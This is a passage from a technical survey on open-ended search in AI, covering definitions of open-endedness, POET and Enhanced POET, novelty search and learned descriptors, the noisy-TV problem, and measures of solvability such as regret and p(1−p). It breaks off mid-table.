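# Who sets the criteria in open-ended search: novelty, solvability, interestingness and the verifier problem

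## Open-ended search and the criteria inside it

Open-ended search is an approach in artificial intelligence in which a program keeps producing new and worthwhile things without working towards a final goal. Researchers call these things artifacts, and they can be tasks, obstacle courses, robot designs, programs, theorems or research papers. The approach is modelled on biological evolution, which has produced new organisms for billions of years without settling on a best one. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "open-ended" in writing about intelligent machines back to 1969. By the early 2000s it was a central topic in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, because simulated evolution kept running into fixed points or cycles where natural evolution had not. Machine learning took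 it up later, and more than 200 papers in that field used the term in 2022.

A process without a final goal still has to discard much of its output. A criterion is the standard for deciding what to keep, and an evaluator is the procedure, program or person that applies it. Three criteria recur throughout the literature. Novelty is difference from what the search already holds, or from what an observer can predict. Solvability means that someone can do a task or, more narrowly, that the current learner can. Interestingness is whatever makes one new and learnable artifact more worth pursuing than another, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

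In most systems, people chose the criteria before the run began. Everything the search finds later builds on what met those criteria earlier, so the people who set them have considerable influence over where the search goes, even if they never specify a goal.

### The search loop

The search runs in a loop. A program takes an artifact from an archive (the store of artifacts the search builds on) and makes a variant of it, usually with a small random change. An evaluator judges the variant, and the program adds it to the archive if it passes and discards it if it fails. The next round starts from the resulting archive.

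Ordinary optimisation also generates variants and judges them, but it uses one score, fixed beforehand, and keeps whatever raises it. When the score stops rising, there is nothing to gain from running longer. An open-ended search has no such stopping point, because none of its artifacts is the final answer. It keeps artifacts that would look poor by any single score, on the theory that some will turn out to be stepping stones, the field's term for intermediate results that lead to something valuable without resembling it. Microwave ovens, for example, came out of radar research, which a funder seeking better ways to heat food would not have supported.

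The Innovation Engine, an image-evolving program from 2016, keeps the best image found for each category that an image-recognition network can label. Each new variant competes in every category, including those unrelated to its parent. A convincing image of one thing often descends from images of unrelated things, which a search aimed only at that category would have discarded. Novelty search, an older method, goes further and selects only for difference from an archive of earlier results.

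### A definition with an observer in it

For a long time, researchers had no common test for whether a program is open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues proposed a minimal one. An observer, which may be a person or an algorithm, considers a process open-ended if, at any time, the process will later produce something the observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things, but the definition requires little else. A program that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3 and so on passes for any observer that treats each number as new. Sigaud and colleagues recognized this, and suggested either more demanding observers or a process that also invents new kinds of goals.

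Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tightened the idea by asking what the observer can predict. A system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ one after another. The observer has a statistical model which, after the first $t$ artifacts, makes a prediction of some later artifact $X_T$. A loss function $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad that prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever is random in the system. The system is novel if

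$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: stop the observer's education at time $t$ and choose any later artifact. Somewhere beyond it comes another that this observer predicts worse. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that for any given artifact, an observer who has seen more of the history predicts it better. A system is open-ended for an observer when both conditions hold.

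The losses can be arranged in a grid, with the number of observations the observer has learned from down the side and the artifact's position in the sequence along the top. Novelty means that along any row there is always a larger loss further to the right. Learnability requires the losses to fall down each column. This is a strict condition, since a single extra observation that fails to reduce the loss violates it. Hughes and colleagues also offer a looser version in which the loss need only be unlikely to rise.

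A system must be both novel and learnable to be open-ended, as two examples of television sets illustrate. The first set displays random static. An observer soon learns the distribution of the static, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the set is not novel. The second set switches from time to time to an unrelated random channel. It keeps surprising the observer, but earlier channels don't help predict later ones, so the set is not learnable. The earlier definition could not clearly exclude the static example.

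Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the timescale. The same series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, novel but unlearnable for a mouse, and learnable but not novel for an alien who knows all of aerodynamics. Human observers kept seeing new abilities in AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it finitely open-ended over that time horizon.

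Interestingness appears in neither formula. It enters through the observer's choice of $\ell$, because the loss function determines which prediction errors count. Suppose a student follows another laboratory's papers. The formulas allow $\ell$ to measure errors in predicting either the papers' methods or their typeface. The laboratory may be open-ended for years if $\ell$ measures errors about methods, but if it measures errors about typeface, the laboratory stopped being open-ended once it adopted a standard template.

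The definition restricts the choice of $\ell$ in one respect. The observer must fix it in advance and without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore the system's output, invent a more agreeable series of artifacts and declare the system open-ended on that basis. This requirement settles when the choice is made, but not who makes it or on what grounds. Hughes and colleagues name humans as the pre-eminent observers for AI research, but this narrows the choice less than it might seem to, because humans differ so much about what is worth learning. In an appendix, they also describe interestingness as learnability: a reader finds interesting the parts she can learn most from. Someone must still choose $\ell$ under this reading, because learnability in their sense is already relative to it.

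The question of who sets the criteria also remains when the observer is part of the system, which the definition permits. AlphaGo, the Go program, learned by playing against itself, so in a sense it observed its own progress and responded to it. But its training signal was who won, under rules that people had written. Hughes and colleagues say its discoveries are novel and learnable for humans largely because humans invented the game.

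A recent objection comes from another side. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour for ever and never get better at anything. They propose to count useful information instead. Their setting is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees the resulting reward. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and $A$ for the chosen action, the "bit-equivalent" of a reward level $\rho$ is

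$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\,\ge\,\rho} I(\theta;A),$$

the least information about $\theta$ that an agent needs in order to pick actions with an average reward of at least $\rho$. An environment counts as open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time. A bandit with finitely many actions fails, however noisy or rich it is, because naming one action out of $n$ never takes more than $\log n$ units of information.

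This repairs a real gap, and it also replaces the loss function $\ell$ with a reward function $r$, which is supplied by whoever built the environment. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation of societies of language-model agents, describes the general difficulty that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to say beforehand what they will count and along which dimensions, while the systems are supposed to produce novelty along dimensions that nobody foresaw. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes a related problem, which it calls the verifier gap, in which an evaluator may be unable to see the value of a new concept until later work has used it.

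### POET: one cycle

Definitions of this kind leave much to the builder. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) designed one program to invent problems and learn to solve them in the same run. They published nearly every number in it, so readers can see how much they decided themselves.

The problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses. The solver is a simulated walker with a hull and two legs, controlled by a small neural network that takes in 24 sensor values and drives four joints. At each step the walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting its hull or using a lot of torque. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. The researchers chose that threshold because they had observed that it meant a reasonably efficient gait.

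Each course has an encoding, a short list of numbers giving the ranges of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, and keeps each course paired with its own walker. From time to time it makes new courses.

1. It looks for courses whose walkers score 200 or more. Only these may have offspring.
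2. It picks parents at random among them and changes some of their numbers by fixed steps (0.2 for a stump height, say, and 0.4 for a gap width), until it has 512 candidate courses. Each candidate gets a copy of its parent's walker.
3. It runs that walker on the candidate and drops the course if the score is below 50 or above 300. This is a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition with no ranking among those that pass.
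4. It ranks the survivors by novelty, which it computes as the average distance between a course's encoding and the five nearest encodings among all courses admitted so far, including retired ones.
5. Going down the ranking, it tries the walkers from all the other courses on the candidate, gives the candidate the best one, and applies the 50-to-300 test again. A course that looked hard to its parent's walker may be trivial for somebody else's. Those that still pass join the population up to a cap, and when the population is full the oldest courses retire.

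Between these rounds, POET trains every walker on its own course. It uses evolution strategies, which tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and moves its weights towards the alterations that scored well. At intervals, POET tests every walker on every other course in the population.

Step 3 tests for solvability, roughly by the present learner. An earlier system, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a maze only if some current solver could already get through it. POET accepts a course that no walker has solved, provided the inherited walker gets far enough to suggest that training would help. It uses the score window as a stand-in for learning progress, the walker's actual improvement with practice, which other systems use directly. The top of the window is a little odd, because a course counts as solved at 230 but as too easy only above 300. A new course can therefore pass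 the difficulty test when its first walker has already solved it.

Wang and colleagues give two different criteria for step 4. In the supplement, which contains the full procedure, they rank the surviving candidates by novelty. In the main text, they admit the candidates with the lowest scores first when too many pass, which amounts to preferring difficulty. They don't reconcile the two descriptions, though both criteria would push the population outwards.

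### Transfer, and what the runs showed

POET's exchange of walkers between courses is both a training technique and a criterion, since it decides which walkers survive. For each course, POET tests each of the other walkers twice, once as it is and once after a single training step on that course. If the best of these beats the course's current walker, a copy of it takes the current walker's place.

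One POET run shows the benefit of copying walkers between courses. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch, which worked well enough there, but it had stopped improving. At iteration 400, POET made a modified copy of the course with small stumps. The walker on the new course inherited the crouch and kept stumbling until, several hundred iterations later, it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied this walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. When the researchers separately trained the original walker for 3,000 iterations with transfer switched off, it still crouched and reached 309.

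POET made nearly 19,000 replacement attempts in each of three runs, and about half succeeded. Each run lasted up to 25,200 iterations and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. To test whether transfer was necessary, the researchers repeated the runs without it. They classed each course as challenging, very challenging or extremely challenging according to how many of three limits, on stumps, gaps and roughness, it exceeded. All three runs with transfer solved extremely challenging courses, but none of the runs without it did. This is the paper's cleanest result, because the two conditions differ in only one component.

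The comparisons with other training methods look just as lopsided but need more careful interpretation. When the researchers trained fresh walkers directly on three of POET's courses, with five attempts each of up to 16,000 steps, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, against a pass mark of 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. A hand-built curriculum that gradually made the course harder did better at the lowest level of difficulty but fell well short at the other two. Both tests used courses that POET had itself invented and solved, so they show that POET can solve courses these methods can't, but not that it would do better on a course somebody else had chosen. Wang and colleagues say that POET doesn't guarantee reaching any particular target. The curriculum was also given as many training steps as POET used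 along the target's own line of descent, which excludes the steps POET used on unsuccessful branches.

A later paper, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), raises further doubt about what the novelty criterion contributed. It introduced ACCEL, a system that favours levels with high regret, roughly those where the agent falls furthest short of what is achievable. The paper claims that ACCEL produces courses as complex as POET's with a fraction of the computing power and no bonus for novelty. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, partly because POET solves one fixed version of each course while ACCEL has to handle many. ACCEL also trains one generalist, while POET trains a collection of specialists. Still, if the claim holds, courses could grow harder without an explicit reward for novelty, at least in this small world.

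### Enhanced POET: a novelty measure without stumps in it

In POET, the encoding both generated the courses and served as the descriptor, the set of features by which two courses count as similar or different. POET could therefore detect only differences in features that somebody had listed beforehand, and a new domain would have needed a new list. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) separated the encoding from the descriptor.

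PATA-EC, or "Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization", replaces the hand-made descriptor. It is based on the idea that a course is meaningfully new if the walkers rank in a new order on it. POET runs all current and archived walkers on the course and clips their scores at both ends, so that differences among hopeless failures or among easy successes don't count. It then replaces the scores with ranks, scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. The list of ranks describes the course, and the distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists. Novelty is again the average distance to the five nearest neighbours.

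Suppose five walkers rank on flat ground, from worst to best, as (−0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5). The first walks with one leg held up, which wastes energy on the flat. On a course full of high stumps, the same habit helps it get over the obstacles, so it moves from last place to first and the others each drop one place, giving (0.5, −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25). The distance between the two courses is then about 1.12. A third course might have stumps in different places and look quite different, but if the walkers ranked in the same order as on the second, the distance between those two courses would be zero.

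PATA-EC is general because its calculation doesn't use course features such as stumps or gaps, but this generality requires more computation. On the original courses, where the hand-made descriptor was about as good as one could hope for, POET reached the same diversity and difficulty with either measure but used 82.4% more computation with PATA-EC. PATA-EC also treats two courses as identical if their differences don't affect any current walker's rank.

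Because the new measure was general, the researchers could drop the list of obstacles. They instead generated the terrain with a small evolving neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns a height. These networks start out simple and gain nodes and connections by mutation, so the early courses are slopes and the later ones can be jagged in ways that no list of stumps and gaps would describe.

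They also tightened the transfer test. In the 2019 version, a newcomer could replace a good walker after a single lucky run. Now it had to beat the best of the incumbent's five most recent scores both before and after a training step, and POET ran that step only if the newcomer passed the first time. Replacements fell from about 50% of attempts to about 22%, and POET reached the same levels of difficulty with 79.7% of the computation, so more than half of the earlier replacements had apparently been unnecessary. Dropping the training step altogether, however, made the results much worse.

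That left the question of how to tell whether a search with no target is still making progress. Wang and colleagues proposed counting the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS. A course counts if it meets two conditions. It must pass the minimal criterion against all walkers produced so far in the run, including retired ones, so that it is neither trivial nor hopeless for them. POET must also eventually solve it, so that impossible courses don't count. Researchers use ANNECS to monitor the search, but POET doesn't use it for selection.

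In the original system the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET it was still climbing at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000, which the researchers attribute to harder courses taking longer to train on. They attribute the original's plateau to its encoding, which ran out of new obstacles. That is very plausible, but Enhanced POET changes the encoding, the novelty measure and the transfer test all at once, so comparing the two curves doesn't show how much each change contributed. The count also depends on the designers' score limits of 50 and 300, and the same run would get a different total with other limits. "Novel" in the count's name means that no earlier walker finds the course too easy. Most people mean much more than that by the word, and a long series of slightly more awkward hills would keep the number rising.

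Wang and colleagues, who built POET, don't expect the curve to rise for ever. They write that at some point no new terrain will remain that this walker could physically cross, and that the limit will then be due to the domain, not the algorithm. Hughes and colleagues, who count POET as open-ended for a human observer, agree that it will plateau once its agents can solve every terrain the parameters allow.

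### Who set what

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) tested a rival method against an approximation of POET because, it explains, many elements of the algorithm are specific to a 2D walker. The 2020 version of POET removed some of that dependence. It also came closest to letting the search supply part of its own standard, since the walkers that PATA-EC compares are products of the run, and a course that was novel at iteration 1,000 may not be at iteration 50,000. But the researchers set the rule that converts the walkers' ranks into a distance, and the search did not change it.

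| Choice | POET (2019) | Enhanced POET (2020) | Who made it | Could the system change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course encoding | Ranges for stumps, gaps and stairs, plus roughness, each with a maximum | An evolving network that draws the height of the ground | The researchers | In 2019 only the values, within the maxima. In 2020 the network could grow, but it could only ever draw ground |
| Score thresholds | 200 to have offspring, 50 to 300 to enter, 230 to count as solved | The same kinds of limit, with 230 again for solved | The researchers, partly from watching walkers | No |
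| Novelty measure | Distance between encodings, five nearest neighbours | Distance between rankings of walkers (PATA-EC), five nearest neighbours | The researchers | Not in 2019. In 2020 the run supplied the walkers, under a fixed rule |
| Transfer test | Beat the incumbent, with or without one training step | Beat the best of its last five scores, both before and after a training step | The researchers | No |
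| Walker's body and reward | Two legs, four joints, points for moving forward | The same | The makers of the public test environment that the researchers adapted, and the researchers | No |
| Stopping rule | Up to 25,200 iterations | 60,000 iterations in a standard run | The researchers, within their computing budget | No |

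## What counts as novel

POET ranked new courses by their distance from the nearest earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, had already used such distance as the only criterion in novelty search. In their method, a robot controller reproduces if it behaves differently from earlier ones, however badly it performs.

The descriptor of a behaviour might be as simple as the coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. If $\varphi(x)$ is the descriptor of artifact $x$, the novelty of $x$ is

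$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}\big(\varphi(x),\varphi(v_i)\big),$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the $k$ artifacts with the closest descriptors. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) gives the formula in this form, with the descriptor written out. Lehman and Stanley look for neighbours in both the archive and the current population. An artifact enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.

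The descriptor also makes the search feasible. Infinitely many neural networks are possible, but many of them make a robot do the same thing, such as drive into the nearest wall. These networks all have nearly the same descriptor, so once the search has found a few of them, the rest no longer count as novel.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot that has to reach a point in a maze within a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to obstacles, and four indicate the direction of the goal. A small neural network turns the readings into steering and speed. The networks evolve through NEAT, an algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections.

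The researchers ran NEAT with the same settings under three selection rules. The first rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, the second rewarded them for novelty, with final position as the descriptor, and the third assigned random scores. A run succeeded if some robot finished within five units of the goal.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
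| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 (4 in a later passage) | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | No result given |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while the goal-directed search needed 56,334. The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, and the search must pass through robots that finish much further from the goal before it finds one that reaches it. Rewarding closeness to the goal therefore kept selecting robots that were stuck, and did no better than assigning scores at random.

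This is good evidence that a sensible-looking goal can mislead a search. It is weaker evidence that a search can do without knowledge of the task, because the descriptor contained some of that knowledge. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position because they cared where it ended up, not how it got there, and the goal was also a position. In a closed maze, a search that keeps producing robots with new final positions has a good chance of eventually reaching the goal.

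The choice of $k$, the number of neighbours, can also depend on knowledge of the task. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the tests on the original mazes and added harder ones. It gives the original value of $k$ as 15, and describes choosing $k$ for each maze by trying several values and keeping the one that solved the maze most often. The goal therefore influenced the search through the tuning of $k$, even though the program never used the goal for selection.

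### How the descriptor changes the ranking

Lehman and Stanley also varied the descriptor on the hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a run, which makes a descriptor of 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. With a coarse descriptor that divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots in the same square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still solved the maze reliably.

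Changing the descriptor to the robot's distance from the goal hurt novelty search, which then solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Under this descriptor, two robots equally far from the goal count as identical, even if one is in a promising new corridor and the other is in a familiar dead end. Which robots the descriptor grouped together mattered more than how detailed it was.

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the archive holds two robots in a corridor, one that stopped at position 0 after 10 steps and one that stopped at position 1 after 50 steps. There are two new candidates, and $k$ is 2.

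| Candidate | Final position | Steps taken | Novelty by position | Novelty by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 | (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5 | (2 + 38) / 2 = 20 |
| B | 1 | 90 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 | (80 + 40) / 2 = 60 |

The choice of descriptor can change which robot counts as more novel, even when the robots' behavior stays the same. Robot A is nine times as novel as robot B if the descriptor is position, but B is three times as novel as A if it is the number of steps.

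If the distance includes both features, somebody still has to decide how many steps are worth one unit of position, and the idea of novelty doesn't determine that number. Suppose the distance is the difference in position plus $w$ times the difference in steps. A then scores $4.5 + 20w$ and B scores $0.5 + 60w$, so B scores higher whenever $w$ is greater than 0.1.

### Descriptors learned from the search's own data

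Hand-made descriptors require knowledge that designers may not have. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which concerns searches for new sounds, warns that hand-made descriptors may miss important relationships and that descriptors taken from trained classifiers can inherit the biases of the training data. Researchers in quality diversity have therefore tried to derive descriptors from the search itself. Quality-diversity methods typically divide the space of descriptors into cells and keep the best-performing artifact in each.

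Grillotti and Cully's AURORA, described in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), uses an encoder to compress a robot's sensor readings into a few numbers, called the descriptor. The program fills its archive with behaviours whose descriptors differ. It then retrains the encoder on the archive's contents, recomputes the descriptor of every stored behaviour and resumes the search. It retrains less and less often as the search continues. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) mentions two kinds of encoder: principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct them.

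AURORA's designers no longer name the features that matter, but they still choose the sensors, the kind of encoder and the retraining schedule. The encoder is also biased toward whatever accounts for most of the variation in the sensor readings. If a robot's camera faces a busy road, for example, the descriptor might mostly record traffic and little of what the gripper does.

Studies disagree on how much performance is lost by using AURORA instead of a hand-made descriptor. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports a very small loss. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, found a much larger one on some tasks. They placed each method's results in a grid based on the hand-made descriptor and added up the performance scores. For a simulated four-legged robot, AURORA scored 5.57 and the search with the hand-made descriptor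 scored 182.58, in units of ten thousand. AURORA scored lower on five of the six tasks. A version that encodes the robot's whole trajectory instead of just its last state beat the hand-made descriptor on three tasks but scored only 19.24 on the four-legged robot. The grid favours the search that used the same descriptor, though this alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's own method, AutoQD, compares controllers by how often they visit each combination of state and action. Two controllers are close if they spend their time doing similar things in similar situations. From time to time, AutoQD finds the main directions in which the controllers in its archive differ, giving more weight to controllers that perform well, and uses these directions as the new descriptor.

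AutoQD beat the search with hand-made descriptors on all six tasks, even though the comparison used a grid based on those descriptors. The result is impressive, though it comes from only three runs per task. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also report two measures of diversity that don't use the grid, and AutoQD leads on both in four of the six tasks. The grid comparison is better evidence, because the other two measures compare controllers with the same kind of representation that AutoQD uses, so its lead there is expected.

 

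The learned descriptor favoured some behaviours over others. On a simulated two-legged walker, it put too much weight on the foot joints and missed behaviours such as lifting the legs fully. On a running robot, AutoQD collected many slow ways of sliding forward. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also set by hand the scale at which two situations count as similar and kept it fixed throughout the run.

Learned representations have not made hand-made descriptors obsolete. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, used a pretrained model that turns a list of 50 numbers into a behaviour, and searched over those lists instead of the roughly 20,000 weights of a network. On the hardest navigation and manipulation tasks, their search kept finding varied, successful behaviours where the searches over weights found almost none. But they still assumed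 someone would supply the descriptor. They also froze the pretrained model, so the search could find only behaviours the model could already produce.

### Distances in a foundation model

Another approach takes the descriptor from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many uses. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAL, which searches for lifelike computer simulations. ASAL renders each simulation as pictures and passes them to CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet. CLIP converts each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content tend to get similar lists.

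If $z_T(\theta)$ is CLIP's list for simulation $\theta$ at time $T$, ASAL looks for the simulation

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T}\big\langle z_T(\theta),z_{T'}(\theta)\big\rangle\Big].$$

The angle brackets denote similarity. For each moment, the formula finds the most similar earlier moment in the same simulation, and ASAL selects for simulations in which that match is less similar. This is novelty search with $k=1$ and the simulation's own past as the archive.

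Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in a family of grid simulations that includes Conway's Game of Life, which is well known for producing complex patterns from simple rules. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, which is encouraging, but that group contains about 13,000 rules, so the ranking is a fairly loose check on whether the score matches human judgement.

Kumar and colleagues write that their formula "outsources the subjectivity" of measuring open-endedness to the representation. People still choose the foundation model, the family of simulations and how to draw them. The researchers also relied on human taste to decide which representation was good. In a related search for a varied set of simulations, they compared CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, and with raw pixels. They judged CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 and both clearly better than pixels.

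It also influenced where they applied the score. They left out two families of simulations because early trials suggested that novelty would be hard to sustain there, and a third because they suspected it was too flexible to produce meaningful structure. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on a different mode of ASAL, which puts a goal back into the search by having a researcher describe the desired result in words.

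### Random noise

Random noise is a hard test for a measure of novelty, because it is always new but contains nothing to learn. On a screen of 200 dots, each black or white at random, two frames differ in about 100 dots on average. Even if the archive holds a thousand frames, the next frame will usually differ from the closest one in more than 70 dots. Novelty search would therefore keep rewarding static more or less forever if the descriptor were the dots themselves, but would soon stop if it were average brightness, which varies little from frame to frame.

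Hughes and colleagues' observer-based definition excludes static, but distance alone does not. Neither does prediction error, which many reinforcement-learning programs use as a reward for curiosity. An agent that seeks whatever it predicts badly will settle in front of a television showing static, a failure researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991.

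Burda and colleagues put such a television in a virtual maze for their *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, although some still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently given enough time. The researchers point out that a perfect model of the environment would not help, because the agent would still earn the most curiosity reward where events are most random.

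More recently, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested an agent rewarded for prediction error in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells behaved predictably, while the other half produced 200 random binary values on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent had learned less about the predictable cells than an agent that moved at random, with an average error of 7.1 compared with 2.3. The grid was built to produce this problem, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about more natural environments.

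*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the failure to confusing uncertainty from the agent's ignorance, which shrinks with experience, with uncertainty from randomness in the world, which does not. An early remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, so that the criterion required learnability as well as novelty.

Unlimited space, like noise, can produce worthless novelty. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze, robots could drive out into unlimited empty space. Each slightly different direction led to a new final position but did not help the search find a way through the maze. The success rate fell from 39 runs in 40 to 5 in 100. In the original experiment, the walls had helped exclude worthless novelty that the criterion would have rewarded.

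### Novelty that changes the description

In all these methods, novelty means a new point in an existing space. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) also covers novelty that the existing space can't describe. It starts from a model of the system, which describes the types of thing in it, their variables and their relationships. A meta-model supplies the concepts for writing such models.

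Variation is novelty within the model, such as a finch's beak growing longer or the price of an existing product changing. Innovation changes the model, as when a new species enters an ecosystem and the description needs a new type to include it. Emergence changes the meta-model. When single cells first formed organised bodies, a description that included only cells needed the concept of a larger whole made of cells. The next multicellular species was only an innovation, because that concept already existed.

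Banzhaf and colleagues count innovation and emergence as open-ended, but not variation. A car in use, for example, changes constantly but never acquires a new kind of part. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor develops their scheme into exploratory, expansive and transformational open-endedness, and defines each by its relation to the space of possible behaviours.

Whether a change counts as a variation or an innovation depends on the model. If a species dies out, a biologist can set its population to zero, which makes the extinction a variation, or remove the species from the model, which makes it an innovation. Whoever writes the model therefore has some control over what counts as open-ended, much as whoever chooses the descriptor controls what counts as novel.

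A fixed descriptor is a small model with one variable for each number in it. Variation changes those numbers, so the distance formula detects it. Innovation may add a feature that none of the numbers measure. If two artifacts $x$ and $y$ differ only in that feature, then $\varphi(x)=\varphi(y)$ and the distance between them is zero, however important the difference is.

Suppose one of the maze robots learns to push blocks. If it finishes where an earlier robot finished, its novelty score is no higher than that robot's would be, and the search may discard it. The new skill counts only if it takes the robot somewhere new, and even then the search records only the position. Emergence is even harder to register, because if several robots learned to link up and move as one, a list of their separate final positions would have no entry for the group.

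A descriptor that changes during the run can do somewhat better. PATA-EC, the ranking-based measure in Enhanced POET, gains a number whenever a new walker joins the comparison. AURORA's encoder can begin to represent block-pushing after retraining, if the sensors pick it up and it accounts for enough of the variation in their readings. But even after retraining, AURORA still describes every behaviour as a short list of numbers and treats novelty as the distance between lists.

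## What counts as solvable

A maze with no exit can score highly for novelty if no earlier maze resembles it. Most open-ended systems therefore combine novelty with a test of solvability, as POET did with its score thresholds. But "solvable" can mean that a solution exists, that the current learner could find one with more training, or that a particular answer is correct.

These meanings call for different evaluators. A route-finding program can establish whether a maze has an exit. The best evidence of whether a particular robot can learn the route is its record of attempts. A sensor at the exit is enough to confirm that the robot got out. In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof in seconds, though nobody may know beforehand whether a proof exists.

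### Learning progress, regret and p(1−p)

Most research concerns what the present learner can do, and uses its success rate $p$, the fraction of attempts at a task that succeed.

Learning progress is the recent change in that rate. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, a method for choosing training tasks, measure it with two running averages. The average $p_{\text{recent}}$ follows the latest results, and $p_{\text{gradual}}$ smooths it again and so lags behind. Learning progress is then

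$$LP=\big|f(p_{\text{recent}})-f(p_{\text{gradual}})\big|,$$

where $f$ magnifies changes at low success rates. Because of the absolute value, a task also scores highly when the learner is forgetting it.

Regret comes from unsupervised environment design, in which a teacher program makes levels for a student program. A teacher that simply tries to minimise the student's reward tends to build impossible levels. Regret is instead the gap between the best achievable return on level $\theta$ and the student's own:

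$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=U_\theta(\pi^*)-U_\theta(\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the student's policy, $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $U$ is the return. An impossible level has zero regret because even $\pi^*$ gets no return from it, and a mastered level also has zero regret.

Nobody knows $\pi^*$ for most levels, so regret has to be estimated. PAIRED, which *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* compared with POET, trains a second student and uses the difference between the two students' returns as the estimate. If both fail, the estimate is zero, even if the level has a solution. Later methods, such as MaxMC and positive value loss, estimate regret from a single student. MaxMC takes the highest return the student has ever had on the level and subtracts the return the student now expects, averaged over the steps of an attempt. Positive value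 loss averages how far results exceed the student's expectations, ignoring the steps where they fall short.

The learnability score $p(1-p)$ is simpler. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) justify it in *No Regrets* as the chance of a success to learn from, $p$, multiplied by the room left for improvement, $1-p$. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it is highest where the learner's results are least consistent.

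The table compares these measures on six invented tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The regret estimate is the best return so far minus the current average, and learning progress is the change in success rate, without the reweighting.

| Task | Earlier rate | Present rate $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Regret estimate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to succeed | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
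| Nearly finished | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0 |
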